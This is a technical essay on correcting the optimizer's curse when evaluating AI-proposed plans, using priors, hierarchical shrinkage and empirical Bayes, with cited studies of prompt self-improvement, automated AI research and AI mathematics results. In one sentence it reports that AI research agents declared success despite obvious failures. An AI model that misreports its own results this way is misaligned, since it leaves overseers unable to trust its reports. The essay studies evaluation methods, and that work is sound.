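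Choosing a comparison is harder for charities. The estimate for a deworming charity could start from the average deworming charity, health charity, charity of any kind or altruistic expenditure, but nobody has these averages. The spread is just as uncertain. A reader, David Barry, illustrated this with a program estimated to save a life for $100. Suppose the program is among the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500, compared with $260 if they span only one.

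Karnofsky still wants the adjustment, but he would usually leave the prior to intuition. He thinks his brain draws on many classes of cases at once, and that a formal prior limited to those he can name and justify could be much less accurate. He concedes that people can also use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. Christian Smith replies that anyone who can draw a prior can also calculate with it. Otherwise, he argues, they are doing ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian wrongly suggests that they are using a mathematical method.

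Christian Smith is right about the label, and intuition has a further weakness when the plans come from an AI system. If reviewers form their prior while reading a plan, a persuasive text can raise both the score and the prior, so the prior no longer restrains the score. A committee that relies on intuition should at least write down its prior before anyone reads the plans.

Karnofsky is more convincing on weak priors. He objects to people who say that they know little beforehand and can therefore take rough estimates more or less literally. Even the few actions whose consequences a person has observed give some idea of what actions usually achieve. He also objects to arbitrary discounts, because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 1,000 whose error has a standard deviation of 1,000 has a corrected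 value of about 0.001. Someone who cuts the estimate by 99% and feels cautious still has 10. (The exact figure depends heavily on the normal tails.)

The point about weak priors also limits what Christian Smith's argument can establish. Even if ignorance isn't a probability distribution, an analyst who accepts a plan's raw score acts as if it were a flat one. Smith doesn't recommend accepting raw scores. He would favor options that look good under several models, learn more about the subject and fund work whose results show up quickly. These habits are sensible, but a committee comparing a plan that scores 3.55 with a current program worth 2.5 still has to decide whether to switch, and it can't use general skepticism to work out whether 3.55 should become 3 or 2.

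### Every plan belongs to many classes

Even an unprecedented plan resembles many past cases. Suppose an AI system proposes to eliminate malaria with an engineered fungus. That plan is a public health campaign, a release of a modified organism, a biotechnology project and an AI proposal, and each class has a different record of success. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

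Statisticians who define probability as a frequency have long known about the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other accounts of probability also face it if they give any real guidance about what to believe. Part of his answer is that probabilities are always conditional. The question "How likely is this plan to work?" is incomplete until someone specifies what to take as given, and the correct answer can depend on what they specify. He concedes that this does not settle which answer a person should act on.

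The problem of choosing a comparison class also applies to familiar plans. A new restaurant is also a small business, a tenant on a particular street and a venture by a particular owner, yet lenders manage to estimate its chances. An unprecedented plan differs because its narrowest classes contain no past cases.

### What "nothing like it" implies

Cases are exchangeable for a judge if, before seeing the outcomes, the judge has no information that would justify treating them differently. Formally, shuffling the cases' labels doesn't change the judge's joint probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a judge who regards an unlimited sequence of cases as exchangeable must treat them as independent draws from a single distribution, which the judge may not know. The outcomes of some cases are then evidence about that distribution, and so about the next case.

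Exchangeability therefore depends on what the judge knows as well as on the plans. A reviewer who has only the titles of 100 plans may have no reason to treat them differently, but a chemist looking at the same plans has a reason if she notices that plan 17 needs an illegal solvent.

When nothing like a plan has been tried, the judge has no outcomes from a narrow class to compare it with, but still has outcomes from broader classes, such as ambitious plans that looked promising to competent reviewers. The plan's novelty is therefore a reason to use a broad class rather than no class at all. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error of estimates*, describe the same mistake among life scientists, who often believe they have no prior information because nobody has studied that treatment in that population with that outcome. They reply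 that being one more study in the life sciences is already a lot of information. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure and IT projects, similarly criticizes planners who ignore how earlier projects went because they consider their own unique.

A judge may ignore features of a plan for convenience, but not features that are likely to matter, and novelty probably does. The broad comparison class should therefore consist of plans that were novel when proposed, including failures that few people remember. A list of famous inventions would make the prior far too optimistic.

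### Shrinking a trial toward all other trials

Medicine has the best worked example of a very broad reference class. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main result of 23,551 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which covers all of health care. A trial's z-value, its estimated effect divided by its standard error, equals its signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because van Zwet and colleagues know the distribution of the noise, they can remove it from the distribution of z-values to get the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, which they use as the prior for a new trial.

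They applied the correction to ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of two ways to guide the treatment of septic shock. The estimated hazard ratio for death was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.02. On the logarithmic scale, the correction shrinks the estimate from −0.29 to −0.18, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.84. The prior takes into account only that the trial was randomized, not the disease, the treatment or the number of patients.

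Such a crude prior still helps. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) found that statistically significant results in the same database tend to seriously overstate the true effect. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (Gelman, 2023) reports a follow-up test in which shrinkage roughly halved the mean squared error, about as much as doubling the number of patients would. This reduction is an average over the database that supplied the prior, so it doesn't show how well the prior would work elsewhere.

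The choice of class still matters a great deal. Van Zwet and Gelman fitted a separate prior to 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large late trials that usually precede approval of a drug. Under that prior, an estimated effect with a z-value of 1.96 shrinks to 87% of its original size. The same estimate shrinks to 63% under the prior from all 23,551 trials, and would shrink to 59% under a prior from 86 replications of psychology studies. For a phase 3 trial, the narrow class is better because it is more relevant and 178 results are enough to fit a simple prior.

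A broader class can have a narrower prior and so shrink estimates more, as the phase 3 trials show. Van Zwet and Gelman explain that widening a class may mostly add cases with small effects. An analyst who moves to a broad class out of caution can therefore end up with a stronger correction, and shouldn't take this as a sign of error.

The medical numbers do not apply to AI plans. Researchers choose a trial's size so that it can just detect the effect they hope for, which keeps effects and standard errors on a similar scale, but nobody adjusts a reviewer's error to the value of a plan. The Cochrane prior also has a mean of zero because it treats benefit and harm symmetrically, whereas the mean value of a batch of plans is one of the main things the analyst needs to know.

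A reader of Gelman's post objected that shrinkage is unfair to outsiders whose study really is better than the earlier ones. Van Zwet answered that the outsiders could put this information into the prior, but that other people might not be convinced and might prefer to treat the study like any other. Another reader added that every designer would make the same case, including the designers of the trials already in the database. AI developers will raise the same objection, saying that their new system plans better than its predecessors, as the developers of those predecessors did. Given how fast AI systems have improved, the claim may well be true. A hierarchical model can give it partial weight, which is better than ignoring it or accepting it in full.

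### Combining nested classes

The analyst lists nested comparison classes, from narrow to broad, before seeing any scores. Otherwise the analyst can too easily pick the class that favors the preferred plan. One reader of Gelman's post would insist that clients commit in advance and allow no changes afterward.

| Class | What its record covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plans by this AI system | The system's own strengths and bad habits | Almost everything at first, because few or no outcomes exist |
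| Plans of this kind, by people and earlier systems | The usual obstacles in the field | Whatever the new system does better or worse |
| All ambitious interventions that looked promising beforehand | How often promising ideas fail | The field and the proposer |

The analyst then needs to decide how far the members of each class can differ. For an AI system, write m_new for the mean true value of its plans and M for the mean of the earlier systems' means. The hierarchical model has two steps:

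m_new = M + a deviation with standard deviation γ,

μ = m_new + a deviation with standard deviation τ.

The first deviation belongs to the system, and the second belongs to the individual plan. If someone carries out n randomly chosen plans by the new system and their true values average x, the best estimate of m_new in the normal model is

Wx + (1 − W)M, where W = γ²/(γ² + τ²/n).

With γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, no outcomes means relying entirely on M. Four outcomes get half of the weight, and 36 get 90%. The analyst never has to choose between the narrow class and the broad one, because the weight moves to the narrow class as its record grows. The same formula works one level up, where the record of plans of this kind competes with the record of all ambitious interventions. (Records of AI proposals do exist, but they are short.)

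This handles much of the reference class problem, but someone still has to choose the list. Some classes also overlap without one containing the other, like biotechnology projects and AI proposals in the malaria example. A model can include both, but it then needs a spread for each.

γ is the hardest number to estimate because each earlier system provides only one data point. Even if an analyst knew the mean plan value of each of five earlier systems exactly, a 95% interval for γ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation of those means. With fewer systems, the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about γ. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (2020) gives an example in which an analyst uses an earlier trial of fetal monitoring to improve the estimate from a later one. Under one reasonable assumption about how much such trials differ,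 the later trial's own result gets at least 72.5% of the weight. Doubling the assumed scale of the differences raises this minimum to 78.7%.

If each AI system's plans have been better than those of the system before it, the systems are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would hide the trend. The analyst can then let M follow the trend and use γ for deviations from it. Extending the trend to a much more capable system adds uncertainty, so γ should be larger in that case.

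### A new system's hundred plans

Suppose a new system submits 100 plans. Earlier systems give M = 0, γ is 0.5, and τ and σ are both 1 as before. Before anyone scores the plans, the average true value of N of them has variance

γ² + τ²/N.

This gives a standard deviation of 0.51 for 100 plans and 0.50 for 10,000. The luck of individual plans averages out, but the system's deviation is the same for every plan in the batch. An analyst who adds γ² to the variance of each plan and then treats the plans as independent would be far too confident about the batch, putting the standard deviation of the average at only 0.11 for 100 plans.

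If the analyst knows the shared bias b, they can work out how good the new system is, m_new, from the average score. But reviewers may be more generous to a new kind of proposer than to earlier ones, as the experts in the study by Si and colleagues were to AI ideas. Suppose the analyst expects b to be zero, with a standard deviation σ_b of 0.5. The table shows the analyst's remaining uncertainty about m_new after scoring, as a standard deviation.

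| Plans scored | Shared bias known | Shared bias uncertain (σ_b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

When the bias is uncertain, scoring a hundred times as many plans barely helps. A high average score may come from a better system or from more generous reviewers, and every further score has the same ambiguity. Carrying out ten randomly chosen plans and measuring their value exactly would reduce the standard deviation to 0.27, even without any scores.

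The ambiguity affects what the analyst should expect from the winner. Write V̄ for the batch's average score. In a large batch, the best estimate of m_new is

M + (V̄ − M) × γ²/(γ² + σ_b²),

and a plan's corrected estimate is this figure plus w(V − V̄). Say the 100 plans average 1, well above the 0 expected from earlier systems. The top score is then about 4.55, which is 3.55 above the average. With w = 0.5, the winner's lead over the average plan shrinks to 1.77. The rest of the estimate depends on γ.

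| Assumed γ | Estimate of m_new | Winner's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no different from earlier systems) | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.57 |
| Unlimited (earlier systems are irrelevant) | 1.00 | 2.77 |

The last row is the closest the model comes to the view that past cases are uninformative about the new system. Even there, the correction removes 1.77 of the winner's 4.55. So an analyst who knows τ and σ, for instance from two judges with independent errors, can remove most of the optimizer's curse without any record of earlier systems. Christian Smith's argument goes too far on this point. Without that record, the analyst can't determine the level of the whole batch, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in this example.

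That level doesn't change the ranking of the 100 plans, but it can determine whether the committee should carry out any of them. If the current program is worth 2.5, the committee should keep it when γ is 0.5 and switch when γ is 1. Two careful analysts with the same scores and error estimates could disagree about whether to switch, because one thinks AI systems differ more from one another than the other does.

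## Estimating a prior from data on AI proposals

The best data for estimating M, γ and τ in the hierarchical model is a record of what AI proposals turned out to be worth. An analyst can create such a record by carrying out some proposals. Without outcomes, an analyst can still try to infer the prior from the candidates' scores, but the result then depends heavily on the error estimate.

### Carrying out a random sample

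A pilot is a sample of proposals that someone carries out, or measures accurately, to learn the prior or the error. The analyst draws n proposals at random from all the system's proposals and records their true values. Their average estimates the prior mean m with a standard error of τ/√n, and their standard deviation estimates the prior standard deviation τ with a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n). If measuring the outcomes adds noise, the analyst subtracts the noise variance from the sample variance before taking the square root to estimate τ.

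Suppose a pilot of 20 plans gives the values in the running example, m = 0 and τ = 1. The 95% interval for τ runs from 0.76 to 1.46. With σ = 1, that puts w between 0.37 and 0.68, and the estimated value of the plan that scored 3.55 between 1.30 and 2.42. Uncertainty about m widens this range a little. Twenty outcomes therefore show that the raw score is far too high, but leave the size of the correction uncertain.

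If the pilot plans also have scores, the analyst can fit a straight line that predicts true value from score. In the normal model this line gives the corrected estimates directly:

expected true value = m + w(V − m − b).

The slope is w, and the intercept absorbs the shared bias, so the analyst doesn't need separate estimates of σ and b. With 20 plans, the standard error of the slope is about 0.12. But the highest of 20 random scores averages only 2.64, so the analyst has to extrapolate well beyond the data to reach a winner at 3.55.

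### Using only the candidates' scores

Most committees will have 100 scores and no outcomes. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores themselves. The simplest version uses the mean of the scores as m and subtracts the error variance from the variance of the scores to get τ². If the scores have variance S², the shrinkage weight is

w = 1 − σ²/S².

The scores in the running example have a variance of 2.0, and the answer depends on the error variance that the analyst assumes.

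| Assumed σ² | Implied τ² | w | Corrected estimate for a score of 3.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

If the analyst knows σ² exactly, 100 scores give a 95% confidence interval for w of 0.35 to 0.63, about as precise as the estimate from 20 outcomes, and scoring a plan takes far less work than carrying it out. But more scores don't correct an error in σ². If the true error variance is 1.8 and the analyst believes it is 1, then 10,000 scores will give a precise but wrong estimate of 0.5 for w.

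In a small batch, subtracting σ² from the variance of the scores can also give a negative number. With four plans from the running example, this happens about 32% of the time. The analyst then sets τ² to zero, and every plan gets the same corrected estimate.

The analyst can't detect a shared bias from the scores either, because a better batch and a more generous reviewer produce the same scores. With a prior from outside the batch, a bias of b raises the corrected estimates by only wb. When the analyst takes m from the scores, the bias also raises the prior mean, so the corrected estimates are too high by the full b. With b = 1 and w = 0.5, the error is 1 instead of 0.5. It therefore makes sense to estimate the prior's spread from the scores and its mean from a pilot, even a small one.

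### Methods that do not assume a normal prior

Internet companies have used empirical Bayes on a large scale because they test thousands of product changes in randomized experiments (A/B tests). *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide. At Microsoft's Bing search engine, the average experiment changed a key metric by −0.0012%. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data has a standard deviation of 0.0182, and a typical experiment with 20 million users has a standard error of 0.0224. These values give w = 0.40, although a heavy-tailed prior describes Bing's ideas better.

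Tweedie's formula gives the corrected estimate without any assumption about the shape of the prior. Write g for the prior density, φ_σ for the normal density of the error, and f for the density of the scores. Then

f(V) = ∫ g(μ) φ_σ(V − μ) dμ.

Differentiating with respect to V brings down a factor of (μ − V)/σ² inside the integral:

f′(V) = ∫ g(μ) φ_σ(V − μ) (μ − V)/σ² dμ.

Dividing by f(V) turns the right-hand side into an average over the true values that could lie behind a score of V. So f′(V)/f(V) equals the expected true value minus V, divided by σ², and

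corrected estimate = V + σ² × d/dV log f(V).

The formula does not contain the prior g, so the analyst needs only σ and the density f of the scores. Where f falls as scores rise, the slope of log f is negative and the formula lowers the scores. For normally distributed scores the slope is −(V − m)/(τ² + σ²), which gives the same formula as before.

Lindsey's method is a common way to estimate f, as Azevedo and colleagues note. The analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, models the logarithm of the density as a polynomial and fits it to the counts with a Poisson regression. This works well in the middle of the distribution, but the winner's score is in the tail. In a batch of 100 plans from the running example, only 1.7 scores on average exceed 3, so the estimated slope at 3.55 depends on one or two plans and on the choice of polynomial.

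Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimates the prior itself, again without assuming a shape. It seeks the distribution of true values that makes the observed scores most probable. The analyst starts with equal weights on a fine grid of possible true values. For each plan, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each grid value given the plan's score. Averaging these probabilities over all plans gives new weights, and the analyst repeats the two steps until the weights stop changing. Each plan can have its own σ, which is useful when the error grows with novelty. The estimated prior never extends above the highest score, and with 100 plans its upper end depends on very few of them.

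Coey and Cunningham's experiment splitting, which the guide also covers, avoids estimating the prior. The analyst randomly divides the users of each A/B test into two halves, measures the effect in both, and learns to predict one half's result from the other's. Because the errors in the halves are independent, one result can help predict the other only through the real effect. The prediction can also use other features of the change being tested.

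If a whole experiment has an error variance of σ² = 1, each half has an error variance of 2. With τ = 1, regressing one half on the other gives a slope s of 1/3, which is the right weight for half an experiment. The right weight for the whole experiment is 2s/(1 + s) = 1/2.

Nobody can divide a plan into two halves in this way. Scores from two judges could replace the halves, but if the judges make the same mistakes, the method learns to predict those mistakes. All three methods require knowing something about the error. Tweedie's formula and maximum likelihood require σ, and splitting requires the two scores to have independent errors.

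### A test on instructions that models rewrote themselves

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tried both procedures on AI proposals whose true values they could measure. In each round, a language model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then proposes four rewrites of the instruction. The system scores the rewrites on a small test set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. They took a rewrite's true value to be the change in accuracy on 600 held-out questions, measured with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

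The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. After 20 rounds with 16 test items, the adopted instruction's score on those items exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

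For the pilot, Hu and Tang measured every rewrite in separate runs, including the ones the system rejected. The first round started from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on that sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite in these later rounds lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and a few lowered it far more.

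The table shows the pilot priors, in percentage points, and how much the 16-item scores overstated the gains from the rewrites that new runs adopted in their first round.

| Model and task | First-round prior (m, τ) | Later prior (m, τ) | Rewrites adopted | Observed overstatement | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 5.6, 8.6 | −9.4, 7.1 | 6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −6.8, 6.1 | −4.6, 5.1 | 4 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
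| 7B, TREC | 4.9, 4.8 | −7.2, 7.2 | 6 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −7.7, 5.1 | −2.8, 7.6 | 5 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| All four | | | 21 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

The predictions are close to the observed results overall, but they are off by 2 to 6 points in individual settings. The close overall agreement is also partly luck, since the 95% interval for the average difference runs from −3.4 to 4.0. The averages were 3.2 observed and 3.8 predicted with 64 items, and 0.1 observed and 1.3 predicted with 256 items. The system adopts only rewrites that appear to help, and these have more favorable errors than the rest, so the prediction has to account for this selection. Ignoring it would have lowered the prediction from 9.0 to 6.0.

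In later rounds, the model overestimated how inflated the measured gains were. With 16 items, it predicted that gains for rewrites that replaced an earlier winner would be 9.7 points too high, but they were 5.2 points too high. This is probably because the current instruction had already won on the same 16 items, partly by luck. A new rewrite has to beat that inflated score, so its measured gain contains less luck. The prior may have been fine, but the error model no longer described the scores.

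#### Using the prior to decide

The four rewrites in a round share an error, because the system compares them all with the same current instruction on the same items. Hu and Tang therefore correct a rewrite's lead over its batch separately from the batch's average. With K rewrites and a shared error of variance σ_b²,

corrected estimate = m + w(V − V̄) + u(V̄ − m), where u = τ²/(τ² + σ² + Kσ_b²).

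Without a shared error, u equals w and this is the usual formula. A shared error makes u shrink toward zero as the batch grows, because a high average is increasingly likely to reflect that error.

Their acceptance rule adopts the best rewrite only if both its corrected estimate and its measured gain are positive. In a replay of single decisions with 16 fresh items each, the rule gained 0.77 points per decision over greedy acceptance, mostly by rejecting rewrites. It adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and 59% of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful.

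The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 items, runs using the rule ended 2.1 points below greedy runs on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). The difference was significant only on GSM8K, where the rule did 5.7 points worse. The prior for that task came from one pilot run, so its first-round values depended on at most four rewrites.

The later prior for GSM8K was also too weak to have much effect. If errors are independent, a rewrite's corrected estimate is positive when its measured gain exceeds −mσ²/τ². If σ is 10 points, which is plausible for 16 items, the threshold for GSM8K is 4.8 points. One extra correct answer is worth 6.25 points, so any apparent improvement passes. For the 1.5B model on TREC, the threshold is about 19 points, or three answers. The adoption counts are consistent with these thresholds. The rule adopted 15 rewrites on GSM8K and greedy acceptance adopted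 16, compared with 12 and 22 on TREC. The weak prior may explain why the rule didn't help on GSM8K, but not why it did worse.

#### Shrinkage from the batch's own scores

The system can also estimate w without a pilot. Each rewrite gets every test item right or wrong, so the system can use the disagreements between rewrites to estimate the noise in a 16-item comparison. It then subtracts that noise from the spread of the scores to estimate τ². It should subtract only the noise specific to each rewrite, because a shared error shifts all the scores together without spreading them out. Hu and Tang later found that their pilot calculation had also subtracted the shared error, which made its values of τ too small.

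Estimates of w from the scores were off by 0.10 on average. With 16 items, the winner's measured lead over its batch exceeded its true lead by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage brought the average error to within 0.6 points. A single run's estimate was much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

Across 151 complete runs with 16 items, the total reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this to 0.7. But errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points. Shrinkage corrected too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks. The remaining error is common to all the rewrites in a batch, and removing it requires fresh test items.

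An earlier version of the acceptance rule estimated m as well as τ² from the run's own recent rounds. In one setting with 64 items, it gained 11.6 points while greedy acceptance gained 17.8, and it did worse in all three runs. Hu and Tang attribute this to the estimate of τ², which was based on a handful of rewrites. During development, that estimate had once fallen to almost zero, and the rule adopted rewrites that had scored worse than the current instruction. When τ² is near zero, the rule gives the scores almost no weight and relies on its estimate of the average rewrite.

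The same formula also underpredicted how much GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, overstated its gains. Starting from a strong program and selecting on 16 items, GEPA reported gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The overstatements were therefore 23.4 and 20.9 points, while the formula predicted 15.2 and 12.2. GEPA's candidates had already survived selection on the same 16 items, so they were no longer a fresh batch.

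### Running AI research ideas automatically

Research ideas are larger plans than rewritten instructions, and the group that had experts carry out AI research ideas has since automated the work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to improve two training programs, write the code and run the experiments. One trains a small model to solve mathematics problems and has a baseline accuracy of 48.0%. The other trains a language model from scratch for 25 minutes and has a baseline loss of 3.255, where lower is better.

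Each model searched for ten rounds and produced 500 ideas for the first program and 800 for the second. The table separates ideas that only changed settings from ideas that required new code.

| Model and type of idea | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, best | Loss, average | Loss, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | | 3.255 | |
| GPT-5, settings | 45.0% | 50.2% | 3.254 | 3.195 |
| GPT-5, new code | 44.5% | 60.0% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
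| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, settings | 48.4% | 69.4% | 3.251 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, new code | 45.0% | 67.4% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, settings | 44.4% | 50.4% | 3.329 | 3.147 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, new code | 46.5% | 61.6% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Five of the six average accuracies are below the baseline, so the average idea made the program worse. A prior on the gain of such ideas over the existing program should therefore have a negative mean, even though the best results are impressive. The best accuracy, 69.4%, is slightly higher than the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The best idea for the second program cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts have reached it in 2.1 minutes.

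The results are also lopsided. GPT-5's ideas with new code raised the loss by 0.64 on average, and the best of them lowered it by only 0.085. A normal prior fitted to results like these would get most of its spread from the large failures, so its τ would be too large for the promising ideas and it would shrink their scores too little.

Anyone who takes a prior from this table should allow for how the search worked. The ideas aren't a random sample of first drafts, because from the second round on, the models received earlier results and built on the successes. The 69.4% is the highest of 500 results on the questions used for selection. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on other data or at a larger scale.

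An average over completed experiments also leaves out ideas that never ran. In an initial test with 50 ideas per model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run on the first program and 90% on the second. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%. The value of a plan therefore depends on who carries it out, so a pilot should use the same people or systems that will carry out the chosen plan. The analyst also has to decide what value to assign to a failed attempt. If the organization can go back to its existing program, it loses only the resources it used on the attempt.

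Training a model on outcomes also changes the prior. Si and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding each idea with its measured accuracy, or zero if it failed to run. On the first program, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. On the second program, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. A pilot run before the training would have given the wrong mean for the trained model and overestimated the variety of its ideas.

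Outcome records for whole research projects are far smaller. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine learning papers. Three attempts failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the fourth. One success in four is compatible with any success rate from about 1% to 81%. The agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so their own reports are not a reliable source of outcomes.

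### A base rate from mathematics

The largest record comes from mathematics, but it took a second release to make it usable for an analyst. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solved problems, each costing roughly $2,000 in computing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. An analyst needs that number because ten successes in ten attempts would call for a very different prior from ten in a thousand.

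In its October release, OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given an internal model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or advanced about 9.3% of the problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. These withdrawals hardly change the rate.

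For outcomes that either happen or don't, the base rate does the work of the prior mean. Suppose a reviewer who reads only an outline of an attempt calls it promising in 80% of the cases that will succeed and 10% of the cases that will fail. With a base rate of 9.3%, a promising attempt succeeds with probability

0.093 × 0.8 / (0.093 × 0.8 + 0.907 × 0.1) = 0.45.

A reviewer who started from even odds would put it at 0.89.

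The 9.3% combines full solutions with partial progress and does not measure how much each result is worth. It also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, since the same model would have had a higher rate on easier problems. People had also posed these questions, whereas an AI system that proposes a plan chooses the goal, the method or both.

### How far these records apply

Hu and Tang tested whether a prior estimated from a pilot works for a different model or task. In single decisions with 16 fresh items, a prior from the other Qwen2.5 model on the same task still gave 0.88 points more per decision than greedy acceptance. A prior from the same model on a different task gave 0.60 points more, but an ordinary significance test, which needs no pilot, did just as well in that case, so the borrowed prior had contributed little more than general caution.

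A newer model can change one part of the prior and barely change another. On Banking77, the first rewrites by the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while those by the newer Qwen3.5-4B raised it by 14.0. Each figure comes from a single round of about four rewrites. After the first round, the average rewrite was harmful for both models. Someone relying on a pilot with the older model would have been badly wrong about the newer model's first proposals, but right that its later ones would be harmful on average.

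A larger pilot on the old system doesn't solve this, because it leaves the difference between the two systems as uncertain as before. Testing a few plans from the new system would be a better use of the money.

A prior can be estimated from data on AI proposals when outcomes arrive quickly, as they do in all the large records discussed here. A system can score an instruction in minutes and run a training experiment in under an hour, and a computer can check a formal proof. A plan to reform a school system might take five years to show results, and people would still disagree about whether it had worked. By then the organization would be choosing among plans from a much later AI system.

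A prior from the quick cases could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a slow, expensive plan. Developers can train a model on thousands of checked proofs but not on thousands of school reforms, so its plans for schools may be worse than its record in mathematics suggests. But a working training program is hard to improve because people have already tuned it, and a problem nobody has worked on may offer easier gains. An analyst who borrows one of these records for a slow, expensive plan should therefore treat that record as one member of a broad class and allow a large γ for the difference.

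## Stating a prior from judgment, world models or known limits

When no past plans with recorded outcomes are similar enough to base a prior on, the analyst can ask experts or a language model for one, derive one from theories about how the plan would work, or start from limits on what any plan could achieve. All of these sources give numbers even for a plan that nobody understands, so getting a number is no reason to trust it.

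### Asking experts

Karnofsky would usually leave the prior to intuition. In structured elicitation, experts write their intuition down as a distribution, which other people can question. In one well-known protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts judge alone, discuss their answers, and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

The analyst first defines the quantity, such as the true value of a plan drawn at random from the system's output. The experts then give quantiles, because few people have an intuition for standard deviations. For example, an expert might think that half of the plans are worth less than 0, one in twenty less than −1.6, and one in twenty more than 1.7. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the prior's standard deviation τ is 3.3/3.29, or about 1.

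Next, the analyst tells the expert what these answers imply. About 16% of plans would be worth more than 1, the best of 100 would be worth 2.51 on average, and with σ = 1 a plan that scored 3.55 would be worth 1.77. If any of this seems implausible, the expert can change the quantiles, as long as nobody has seen the real scores.

An expert may give a wide range because the plans differ a lot or because the expert doesn't know how good the system is. The analyst should therefore ask first about the average of all the plans, then about how far individual plans fall from it. The first answer gives M and γ, and the second gives τ. Only a large τ justifies keeping more of the winner's lead over the rest of the batch.

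Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, note that experts can be overconfident. Suppose an expert's 90% range contains only half of the plans. If the true τ is 1, the expert's answers imply a τ of 0.41, which lowers w from 0.5 to 0.14 and the winner's estimate from 1.77 to 0.51. Overconfidence about the plans makes the correction too strong. If the same expert also supplies σ and understates it by the same factor, the two mistakes cancel, because w depends only on the ratio of τ to σ.

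The analyst can test experts on questions with known answers, such as the results of earlier programs, and give more weight to those who do well. But an expert who is well calibrated on human plans may still not know how good the best plans of a more capable system are, and the prior's upper tail depends on that. It is better to ask such experts how often promising projects in the field succeed, or how much of the problem remains to be solved, than to ask whether a mechanism they can't understand will work.

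### Asking language models

An analyst can get answers to the same questions from a language model in seconds by describing the class of plans and asking for quantiles of their true values. If the analyst instead asks the model to predict the value of one particular plan, the prediction is another score with its own error, and it needs a prior like any other score.

Early tests were discouraging. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked language models for priors on 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular combination of health conditions. Each prior was about as informative as five data points, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions of this kind. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only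 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

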